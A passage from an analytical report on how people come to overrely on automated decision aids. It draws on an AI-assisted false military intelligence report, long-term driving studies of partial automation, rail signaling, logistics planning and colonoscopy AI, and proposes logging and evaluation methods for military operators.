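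It is uncertain whether Minab involved overreliance. If every source available to the operators listed the building as a military site, checking those sources more carefully would not have saved the school, and the failure was in maintaining the data. If the operators had easy access to a current image or map, they could have discovered the error. The pace of the campaign does not show whether they relied too heavily on the system. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but nobody can calculate how long reviewers spent on each target without knowing how many people reviewed them and how much of that work took place before the war.

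### The intelligence report on a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report written with the help of AI had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence report had circulated across the military that spring, during the war with Iran, and described the ship as carrying components for a nuclear weapons program (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

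The public evidence comes from four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's breakdown of what each one said. All four described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said military aircraft were already in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war." All four may have learned of the episode from the same internal account, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

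According to CNN, the error arose when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the intercept. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

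No official account confirms or contradicts this version. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's requests for comment. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, also did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Keating considers the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but CNN's account omits the facts needed to establish it. The analyst may have accepted the chatbot's answer without looking at the manifest, or may have read an ambiguous manifest and reached the same wrong conclusion. The remedy depends on whether the error came in the analyst's first week with the chatbot or after months of good answers. Better initial training might prevent an error of inexperience, whereas complacency would call for repeated probes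 or limits on use.

According to CNN, officials discovered that AI had helped produce the report only when they dug into it. The officers who received the report were therefore relying on a chatbot they may not have known about. If they didn't know, they could not have adjusted their trust to its accuracy, and a trust questionnaire would not have captured their reliance because they would have had no reason to think of the chatbot. Evaluators who study only the person using the chatbot will miss the reliance of people who read its output.

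A check also succeeded in this episode when officials examined the evidence before anyone boarded the ship, as people should as the stakes rise. Outsiders cannot tell how dependable that check was. Officials may always trace a report's sources before such an operation, or someone may have happened to ask a good question that day.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming program at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to explain where their data came from or how uncertain they were. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources. Testing that view would require comparing the rates of false reports among analysts working with and without AI, and a single episode doesn't provide those rates.

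### What an incident leaves out

Incident reports can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is, because they leave out the uses that ended well. In the 2003 war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns among millions of opportunities is a very low rate, though still an unacceptable one.

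Even that comparison does not measure overreliance, because the wrong-cue acceptance rate depends on how many times Patriot misclassified a friendly aircraft and left the decision to its operators. The two shootdowns are consistent with a rate of 100 percent if this happened only twice, or 10 percent if it happened 20 times and crews rejected 18 of the classifications.

The public is much more likely to hear of a system's error if the operator accepted it than if the operator rejected it. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false, is a famous exception because the stakes were so high. When an operator sees from a map that a cue points to a relief convoy and rejects the cue, nobody outside her unit will hear of it. A collection of incidents will therefore make operators look more credulous than they are.

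The operator's earlier experience is usually missing too, and without it a pattern in the errors can mislead. Suppose eight of ten accepted errors involved operators with more than 60 days' experience. This could reflect growing complacency, or those operators may simply have received more of the wrong cues. If they received 80 percent of all the wrong cues, they accepted errors at the same rate as newer operators. If they received half, their rate was four times as high.

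An incident also shows reliance at only one point in time. Investigators who looked only at day 71 would learn that Hale accepted the tanker cue after ten seconds, but not whether she had always worked that way, had slowed down gradually, or was having a bad day. Asking her afterward would be of limited help, because she now knows the cue was wrong and may face punishment if she admits she had stopped checking.

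### The log fields an investigation would need

Investigators could answer most of these questions from a log that was already running before the incident and recorded the fields in the table.

| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| How many uses were uneventful? | Every output with its time, including those nobody acted on, and total hours of use |
| What experience did the operator have? | A code for each operator, the date of first use, the number of outputs seen, and known errors she had noticed or heard about |
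| Had her checking declined? | For every output, the sources she opened before deciding and the time spent on each |
| Could she have found the error? | A copy of the sources available at that moment, with the date of each record |
| Was she hurried or following orders? | The number of outputs waiting, any deadline, and the checking rules in force |
| Had the aid itself changed? | The software version and settings |
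| Did later readers know that AI was involved? | A label that stays with AI-generated content through each report, and a record of who opened the evidence behind it |
| How did the error come to light? | Who found it, when, and from which source |

Each incident points to a different gap. For the Chinese ship, officers would have seen from the label that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and the log would also need to include the analyst's questions, the documents the chatbot retrieved, its answers and any changes the analyst made. For Minab, the dates of the available records would show whether anyone could have discovered that the data were old. For Lavender, the checking rules would help distinguish an officer's carelessness from a commander's decision.

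Some of this would support the Pentagon test manual's existing requirement to document unexpected outcomes. But the manual excludes generative AI, so it probably wouldn't cover the chatbot in CNN's account. CNN also reports that military organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. If each organization designs its own log, investigators may be unable to compare units' records, even if each unit keeps good ones.

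Investigators should retrieve records from ordinary days as well as the day of the incident. If Hale opened the map for 95 percent of cues in her first week and 5 percent in her tenth, while her eleven colleagues stayed above 80 percent throughout, investigators would naturally look at her own habits. If all twelve had fallen to 5 percent in the same week, a new order, a software update or a surge in work would be a likelier cause, and disciplining Hale would leave the other eleven just as likely to accept the next wrong cue.

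## Driving studies of partial automation over weeks and months

Researchers have recorded drivers far more closely than any published study has recorded military operators. Many newer cars offer *partial automation*, which combines adaptive cruise control (holding a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead) with continuous steering to keep the car in its lane. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over, so she supervises an imperfect system, as Sergeant Hale does. The car records when the automation goes on and off, and cameras in the cabin record where the driver looks and what she does with her hands. The records cover ordinary trips. They usually span about a month, though a few studies lasted a year or more.

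Most of this evidence concerns complacency rather than overreliance. A driver who reads her phone while the car steers correctly has stopped monitoring the steering, but she has not accepted an error.

### Volvo drivers in their first month

In the best-known study, ten volunteers each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks in place of their own car. Drivers are supposed to keep at least one hand on the wheel while using the car's partial automation, Pilot Assist. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), from MIT and the nonprofit Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reported the results in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. They counted drivers as disengaged when they handled a phone or the car's electronics, or took both hands off the wheel. Drivers became more likely to disengage the longer they used Pilot Assist. With adaptive cruise control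 alone, they disengaged about as often as in manual driving, or less.

IIHS had all the Volvo footage recoded because the staff who coded the video had made errors, and the estimated effects grew. According to the corrected version of *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers were more than three times as likely to disengage after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, not twice as likely as originally announced. The figure for taking both hands off the wheel rose from 12 times to 17 times.

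In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) then compared the original ten drivers (group A) with 19 new ones (groups B and C). Analysts coded video of driving on controlled-access highways at speeds above 25 miles an hour. For each second, they noted whether the driver was doing something that occupied the eyes and hands, such as holding a phone, using the car's screen, eating or grooming. The table gives the share of driving time spent on these tasks.

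| | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Groups A and B changed much as Hale did. They were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the first two weeks, but more distracted with it in the last two. From the start, Group C was distracted for about a third of the time it drove with Pilot Assist.

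People may multitask more in any mode as they get used to a borrowed car and its cameras, so the manual columns serve as a baseline. Subtracting the change in manual driving leaves a rise in distraction with Pilot Assist of about 8 percentage points in group A and 20 in group B, and a slight fall in group C.

However, these percentages come from very little driving. The ten drivers in Group A together used Pilot Assist for 1.6 hours in the first two weeks and 1.0 hour in the last two. Their time with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5 to 6.2 percent, or from about half a minute to just under four minutes. In the 2024 analysis, the odds of hands-free driving during the last two weeks were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, with a margin of error from 3 to 88. The odds with Pilot Assist were about ten times as high as in the same drivers' first two weeks. Group A's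 rise in distraction could be due to chance.

Group B's rise was statistically significant, but it came from eating, grooming and similar tasks, while use of electronics fell. The group had only 36 minutes of Pilot Assist driving in the last two weeks, and these tasks took up less than nine of those minutes, so one or two long meals could account for much of the increase.

Group C's drivers may have behaved differently for several reasons. Volvo had updated the software twice by then. The first update made automated steering cut out less often, and the second made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The researchers had also changed the recruitment criteria and the drivers' training. Groups A and B heard mainly about the system's limits and proper use, while group C heard about its benefits. Group C also drove more than twice as many highway hours as either other group.

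Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* that group C may have changed faster because of long exposure to roads where the system works well. This is plausible, but the study cannot separate the effect of that exposure from the effect of the training. The Patriot crews described earlier had also learned to trust their system in training, so an evaluator who finds high reliance in week one should look at what the trainers said.

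### How drivers adapted to attention reminders

Most partially automated cars remind drivers to pay attention. In the Tesla Model 3s that IIHS and MIT studied, Autopilot inferred that the driver was holding the steering wheel when it detected small turning forces on it. If it detected none, it displayed a message and a flashing light. If the driver did not respond, it added sounds, and finally slowed the car and shut off automated steering for the rest of the trip.

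*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people for a month as they drove cars with partial automation, which none of them had used before. The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, about one every three miles. Annotators labeled each driver's gaze, hands and activities frame by frame, from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it ended. A second annotator reviewed 30 percent of the clips.

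| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |

Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car's reminders before the reminders became unpleasant. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time they spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between week 1 and week 4, and the share they spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points. They took about 2.8 seconds to return their hands to the wheel in both weeks, but in week 4 they took them off again about a second sooner after the reminder ended.

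Mueller and colleagues draw a mixed conclusion. The reminders shortened drivers' lapses, which probably made each lapse less dangerous, but the lapses became more frequent. An evaluator who counted only escalated reminders would have missed that increase and concluded that drivers were becoming more careful. Drivers lost automated steering, the most severe penalty, nine times in the first week and once in the fourth. But 12 of the 16 cases came from one driver, so they are weak evidence about drivers in general.

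The video also showed that the car's sensor was often wrong about whether drivers had their hands on the wheel. In 52 percent of the first-stage reminders for which annotators could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel but wasn't turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect. In about 3 percent of all reminders, drivers triggered the sensor with a knee or another part of the body. A study that used only the sensor data would have misclassified both groups.

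The study was limited to the seconds around reminders, so it cannot show how attention changed over whole trips. Darkness and sunglasses hid drivers' eyes in about a third of the first-stage clips and in 11 of the 16 clips that ended in a lockout. Tesla also updated the cars' software over the air, and 12 versions ran during the study.

The same adaptation could occur in a military program if the aid withheld each cue until the operator opened the map. Hale would look at the map every time in the first week, but by the tenth she might have learned to open it and close it within a second. The logged source-opening rate would still be 100 percent. Evaluators should judge such a safeguard by how many wrong cues operators catch in simulator probes, and treat compliance as weak evidence that it works.

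### The Virginia Tech study and drivers' stated trust

A much larger study for the US road safety agency, *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018), found no growth in distraction. Level 2 is the industry's term for partial automation. The researchers lent ten cars of five makes to 120 drivers in turn, for four weeks each. The drivers covered 216,585 miles, 70,384 of them with both speed and steering automation on.

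The Virginia Tech researchers coded random 15-second clips instead of whole trips. They compared 1,295 clips with both features on, 1,083 with one on and 1,052 with neither. Drivers were doing something besides driving in about 60 percent of the clips with both features on and 66 percent of those with neither, and this pattern did not change significantly over the four weeks. Drivers doing another task had their eyes off the road 13.2 percent of the time with both features on and 11.7 percent with neither, a difference that could be due to chance.

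Russell and colleagues also asked drivers to rate their trust in the automation from 1 to 7 before the four weeks began, after each of the first three weeks, and at the end.

| | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in speed control | 5.59 | 5.45 | 5.79 | 6.03 | 5.92 |
| Trust in steering | 5.59 | 5.36 | 5.69 | 5.88 | 5.67 |

Trust dipped in the first week before rising, which fits the idea that people begin with high expectations and adjust them after seeing errors. Drivers saw many errors, and complained most often that the car braked hard when traffic slowed and that it did not stay in the center of its lane.

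The researchers counted 247 of the 1,295 clips with both features on (19 percent) as misuse, because the driver had both hands off the wheel, it was raining, or the road was unsuitable. That share did not change significantly over the weeks and was not significantly related to trust. Drivers tended to agree that they could rely on the automated steering while doing something else, with an average rating of 5.6, but they did not do other things more often when it was on.

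These results agree with the weak links between trust and use in the laboratory and aviation studies discussed earlier. But this was not a strong test, because the measure of misuse combined different kinds of decisions. Only 45 of the 247 clips showed hands off the wheel. Most of the others showed drivers using the automation in rain or on the wrong kind of road, and a driver who does that may still be watching carefully.

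IIHS, by contrast, said its Volvo drivers disengaged more "as they develop trust." The results Reagan and colleagues published in 2021 are about behavior, so growing trust may explain them, but the study did not show that it does.

### Where drivers look when the automation goes on and off

The Volvo and Tesla studies both used data from MIT's long-running Advanced Vehicle Technology program, which also records people in cars they own. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021) used recordings of 16 Tesla owners to test whether drivers disengage from driving because Autopilot has been on for a long time. The change came immediately after owners switched Autopilot on. They looked down and at the central screen more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent.

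These owners' lapses therefore seem to have been an existing habit that they resumed whenever they switched Autopilot on. The lapses did not depend on attention fading during a drive, as it faded during some of the half-hour laboratory sessions described earlier.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021), another MIT study, modeled how long drivers looked at each place and where they looked next around 290 occasions when they switched Autopilot off themselves and resumed control. None was an emergency, so the model provides a baseline for routine takeovers but cannot show whether drivers would notice a dangerous error in time.

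Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found that when the automation switched itself off, drivers took shorter looks at the road and glanced back and forth between it and the instrument display, probably to work out what had happened. An aid that suddenly withdrew a mark might similarly draw Hale's attention to its status messages when she should be looking at the video.

### Learning to use a system and checking it less

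A driver who watches the automation less after a month may have learned what it can do or may have become complacent. A single measure often cannot distinguish between the two.

In the Virginia Tech study, when the car asked drivers to take the wheel and their hands were off it, they seemed to respond faster as the weeks passed. But the trend depended on four requests in the first week that drivers had not reacted to within five seconds. Without those cases, response times did not change significantly. Video of the four cases showed the drivers looking ahead in clear weather and light or steady traffic, most with their hands hovering near the wheel, waiting to see what the car would do. Without the video, an analyst could easily have mistaken these deliberate attempts to learn about the system for the drivers' worst lapses.

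Drivers also used the automation selectively. According to Russell and colleagues, the odds that a driver had it on were about half as high in rain as in clear weather, and about twice as high on interstates as on roads through business districts. A driver who knows where a system works can reasonably watch it less there, as long as she watches it more closely elsewhere.

Measures of mental effort help test for this. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) reported on drivers who took the same road test before and after several weeks with a partially automated car. Their performance on a task that measures spare attention suggested that driving with the automation took more effort than driving without it, as expected if they were supervising it properly. Reagan and colleagues (2024) describe a similar experiment in which the effort of driving with automation fell after six weeks, but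 only on the simpler of two highways. Because these drivers relaxed where the road was easier, the change looks more like learning than complacency.

Evaluators could look for the same difference in Hale's log. If she stops opening the map for cues in empty desert but still opens it for 95 percent of cues near roads that relief convoys use, she has probably learned where the aid's errors would matter. If her checking falls equally in both places, complacency is more likely. This comparison works even if the aid gives no wrong cues, but analysts would have to classify locations by risk before they saw how often she checked the map in each.

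### Why the studies disagree

The Virginia Tech and IIHS results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. In the Virginia Tech study, the most common activities besides driving were talking with a passenger and adjusting or monitoring the instrument panel. Some of the instrument panel activity may have been supervision of the automation. IIHS counted only tasks that used the driver's eyes and hands, which are more likely to make a driver miss a hazard.

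The samples also had opposite weaknesses. Russell and colleagues coded about 11 clips per driver with both features on, or less than three minutes of each driver's month. That is enough to estimate an average across 120 people, but it shows almost nothing about how any one driver's reliance changed. Reagan and colleagues coded nearly all of the suitable highway driving, but for only 29 people, most of whom used Pilot Assist very little.

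The studies also used different cars. Most of the systems in the Virginia Tech study could not keep the car centered in its lane, so drivers had to help with the steering. Drivers may be more distracted when the system steers better. More recent work has also found, as IIHS did, that distraction is higher with the automation on. In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues found that drivers began other tasks more often, and spent a larger share of their time on them, when partial automation was on than when it was available but off.

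Experience might also explain some of the disagreement. *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019) analyzed the 120 Virginia Tech drivers alongside 50 people recorded for a year in their own cars. This work led to the proposal that drivers start in a learning phase, when they are reluctant to look away from the road, and later enter an integration phase, when they are more willing to. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues point out in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* that no single study had shown drivers passing through these phases.

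Comparing owners with borrowers cannot isolate the effect of experience, because the groups differ in other ways. Owners chose the car, and those who disliked the automation may have stopped using it. Dunn and colleagues also matched each owner's clips with the automation on to clips with it off, from the same driver at a similar speed, time of day and day of the week, but did not match the borrowers' clips. Owners made fewer errors of judgment, such as speeding, with the automation on than with it off (11 percent of clips compared with 17.5), while borrowers sped more with it on. This difference between the groups could come from experience or from how the clips were sampled.

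Matching matters because drivers choose when to use the automation. Suppose a driver spends 50 hours on easy highways and 50 on busy roads. She looks away 10 percent of the time on the highways and 4 percent on the busy roads, whether or not the automation is on. If she uses it for 45 of the highway hours and 5 of the busy-road hours, she will look away 9.4 percent of the time with it on and 4.6 percent with it off. The automation will seem to double her inattention even though it has no effect.

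Restricting the analysis to one type of road, as Reagan and colleagues did, removes part of this bias. Cooper and colleagues went further by lending cars to 30 people who were new to partial automation, for six to eight weeks of commuting, and telling them not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week. These control days show how the same person drives the same route without it. On the other days, however, a driver might still switch the automation on because she already wants to answer a message, rather than answer the message because the automation is on.

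A larger study may clarify both problems. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a project with more than 230 drivers, each recorded for up to 18 months. The project will examine whether drivers switch the automation on when they plan to do something distracting or are becoming drowsy.

None of the month-long studies shows that reduced attention led to more crashes. In the Virginia Tech study, drivers had 0.18 crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 miles with both features on, and 0.16 with neither on at speeds above 40 miles an hour. These rates are based on only 13 and seven events, respectively, so the study could easily have missed a substantial difference. Reagan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether partial automation makes drivers safer overall. Automation could make distraction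 more common while preventing some of the crashes that distraction would otherwise cause.

### What military evaluators can borrow

The driving studies make a good case for combining a log with video. Cameras showed hands on the wheel that the Tesla's sensor had missed, and they could also show whether Hale looks at a map that her log records as open. Evaluators can film samples rather than every shift. Three 15-second clips a week from each of 60 operators would produce less than ten hours of video in a 13-week deployment. Coding it frame by frame would take much longer, but a small team could manage it, and evaluators could use the results to check what the log appears to show.

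Evaluators should also record a baseline without the aid throughout the study. If they recorded one only before fielding, they could not tell whether operators had become less careful even when working without the aid, as group A did in manual driving. In Hale's unit, operators could review a few scenes a week without the aid's marks. This resembles Cooper and colleagues' control day, but the unit would not lose the aid for a whole shift.

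The corrections to the Volvo results show how much such findings depend on the way clips are coded. Evaluators need written definitions of behaviors such as "checked the map," including a minimum duration, and at least two people should code some of the same clips. The coders should not know whether a clip comes from week 1 or week 12, because a coder who expects complacency may interpret an ambiguous glance as a sign of it.

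Other features of driving that have no military counterpart make it risky to apply the numbers to Hale. Drivers often see the automation make small mistakes, such as drifting toward a line or braking too late. They correct these within seconds and learn where the automation is weak. Hale's aid is wrong once in a thousand cues, and she may never find out which cue was wrong. If frequent corrections keep drivers alert, operators without them could become more complacent than any driver in these studies.

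Drivers also decide when to use the automation, and most can switch it off if it worries them. Hale's unit has assigned her the aid, and with thirty cues waiting she may not have time to work without it. Her rate of use would therefore be much weaker evidence of her own judgment than a driver's is. However, a commander can require her to check every cue, and a colleague can review her decisions, while most drivers have only the car's reminders.

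A commuter's knowledge of where her car's automation works poorly usually remains useful, because nobody alters the roads to exploit its errors. An enemy who learned that a military aid mistook water tankers for launchers, however, could paint or park vehicles to exploit that error, and might wait until operators had come to trust the aid. Operators' experience in the first two months could then be a poor guide to the third.

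## Long-term studies of decision aids in hospitals, railways and logistics

Rail signalers, transport planners and doctors resemble Sergeant Hale more than drivers do, because they have trained for the work, their employer usually chooses the aid, and some have used it for years. Their reliance does not always grow. Some come to trust an aid whose faults they know well, while others overrule it or tire of its alarms. The best-known result is that doctors found fewer growths without AI after three months of using it, but later studies have not confirmed this result.

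### Signalers and automatic route setting

On parts of the British rail network, software called Automated Route Setting sets each train's route and decides which late train goes first. The signaler monitors it and can overrule it by setting a route before the software does, or by disabling it on one stretch of track. Researchers observed 21 signalers, all with at least five years' experience with the software, at four control centers for 90 minutes at a time. They recorded each signaler's activity every five seconds, then asked the signalers to rate 19 statements about the software.

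On average, the signalers spent 48 percent of their time only monitoring, 9 percent intervening, and 22 percent on things unrelated to signaling, such as conversation. The share spent monitoring ranged from 16 to 73 percent and varied widely even between signalers who handled nearly the same trains at the same workstation. Nobody left his workstation for as long as three minutes. After years with a dependable system, these signalers still watched it, although the observer beside them may have made them more attentive.

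Signalers who intervened least reported more trust in the software and a better understanding of how it worked than other signalers did, but their ratings of its competence did not differ. The researchers concluded that understanding may matter more in real control rooms than in laboratories, where reliability has the strongest effect on trust.

The evidence for this is suggestive. The researchers compared high and low groups of five to eight signalers on 19 statements for each of three activities. Nine of the 57 tests were significant, when about three would be expected by chance. Signalers who understand the software may have less need to intervene, or those who seldom intervene may only feel that they understand it. One signaler also intervened far more on one trouble-free day than on another, so 90 minutes may not be enough to classify a person.

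The signalers all agreed that the software performed well in normal running, but they rated it poorly during disruptions. Their trust was therefore specific in Lee and See's sense. The study did not follow the signalers over time, so it cannot show how their trust became specific.

### Planners who overruled correct plans

For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025) interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. The experts had come to trust the system, although they could readily point out its faults. Frequent attempts to improve it disrupted that trust because each change made the system harder to understand and control. Evaluators who follow a military aid through several software versions should therefore check after each update whether operators still know what the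 aid does well.

The experts also overrode correct plans to protect their colleagues' well-being. Suppose the most efficient plan gives one driver a third late finish in a row, and the planner gives the trip to someone else. In a log, this would look like rejecting good advice, but the planner was pursuing a goal that was not built into the software. Evaluators should ask operators about a sample of their overrides before they interpret a high override rate as distrust.

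Interviews of this kind probably overstate how much trust grows, since people who could not tolerate the system may have moved to other jobs. Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), adds experiments, including a delivery-planning task that participants repeated in four sessions over two weeks. Trust and reliance changed differently over time, and people became more tolerant of an AI system's errors as they got used to it. That tolerance helps trust recover after an error, but Kahr cautions that the recovery may not always be appropriate. Hale might notice a wrong cue in her third month and dismiss it as a known quirk, when it would have alarmed her in her first week.

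### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the AI was active only on randomly chosen days. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months after. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence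 interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. The automatic schedule strengthens the study because doctors could not save the AI for difficult patients. The patients' ages do not explain the fall in the detection rate. The rate was 36 percent among patients aged 60 or over and 15 percent among younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by 29 percentage points to account for the whole fall, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59.

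Other changes in the caseload are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived. The centers used the freed capacity to see patients on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons unrelated to age or sex. The reason for referral was missing from the records of more than a third of patients.

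Another reason for caution is that the detection rate with the AI on was 25.3 percent, lower than before the doctors had any AI, though this difference could be chance. In randomized trials, AI raises the rate by about eight points on average. Either the new patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were searching less carefully even with the AI's help. Budzyń and colleagues favor the second explanation and argue that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided skill had already declined. The suspension affected the whole country, so a few Polish centers without AI could have served as a control group and helped to decide between the two explanations.

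Much of the fall also came from the five women in the group, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. That drop accounts for about two-thirds of the 39 missing patients. The rate among the 14 men fell by 2.9 percentage points, which could be chance. A different group of 19 doctors might therefore have shown a much smaller change.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) judges that studies of this kind do not establish how large such effects are or how long they last. In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and two coauthors said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to reach definitive conclusions.

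### Later studies of the same question

Two later studies found no loss of unaided skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied one center that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

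| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | 53, no novices |
| Colonoscopies analyzed | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013 | 4,712, half without AI |
| When doctors worked without AI | On days when it was off | After its removal | In rooms that lacked it |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Inexperienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after | Did not decline |

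The Norwegian figures count patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, whether or not it was an adenoma. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors, because those with higher detection rates performed most of the later examinations.

The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right, although *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in cancer detection, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. The data for the experienced Norwegian doctors are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The studies may also have measured different growths. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed, so the decline may have been mainly in less dangerous growths, some of which would be too small to count in Norway.

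Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss is temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and the experienced ones did their final examinations an average of about four months after their examinations with AI. The study by Okumura and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because those doctors also worked with and without AI during the same period and their unaided detection did not decline. However, they could have improved through ordinary practice over the three years, which could hide a loss caused by the AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a "reassuring signal," but without a group that never had AI, nobody can tell how much those doctors would have improved without it. The formal skilling effect described earlier requires that comparison.

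The experienced Norwegian doctors may simply never have relied on the AI much. Their detection rate did not rise while they had it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. A doctor who pays little attention to the AI's marks has no reason to stop doing her own search. The inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI, so they are a better test of whether reliance erodes skill. But three of the seven performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies after the AI was gone, too few to reveal a modest loss of skill.

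### Whether a loss of unaided skill matters

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of skill may be harmless. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practice that part less and can give more attention to the rest. A doctor might put less effort into scanning each frame and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

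This is a reasonable standard, but the Polish data do not show that the doctors had improved at anything else. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals separately track performance with and without AI and schedule regular practice with the AI off. In Hale's unit, the regular sessions suggested earlier, in which operators work without the aid's marks, would also show whether they could still find a launcher that the aid had missed.

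*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* points out that existing long-term studies mostly track how people rely on AI, not whether they keep the ability to reason without it. An operator who checks every cue carefully could still lose the ability to search a scene that has no cues, so evaluators would need to measure that ability directly.

### When people stop responding to alerts

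Reliance can also fall when an aid raises too many alarms. Pedersen and colleagues report that some doctors found the AI's sound signal especially disturbing, and that false markings could be exhausting. People who see the same warning repeatedly may start dismissing it automatically, which researchers call *warning fatigue*.

Researchers cannot tell warning fatigue from learning using only a log of dismissed alerts. Suppose a hospital aid gives 1,000 alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and 100 of them are correct. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways a doctor's responses might change after six months.

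| | Real alerts acted on, of 100 | False alerts acted on, of 900 | All alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 80 | 450 | 530 |
| Later, if she accepts more | 95 | 765 | 860 |
| Later, if she dismisses more | 40 | 225 | 265 |
| Later, if she discriminates better | 90 | 175 | 265 |

In both of the last two rows, the doctor responds half as often as before. She misses 60 of the 100 real cases in one row and only ten in the other. A hospital that counted only dismissals would treat both results alike, and might retrain a doctor who had learned to recognize false alarms.

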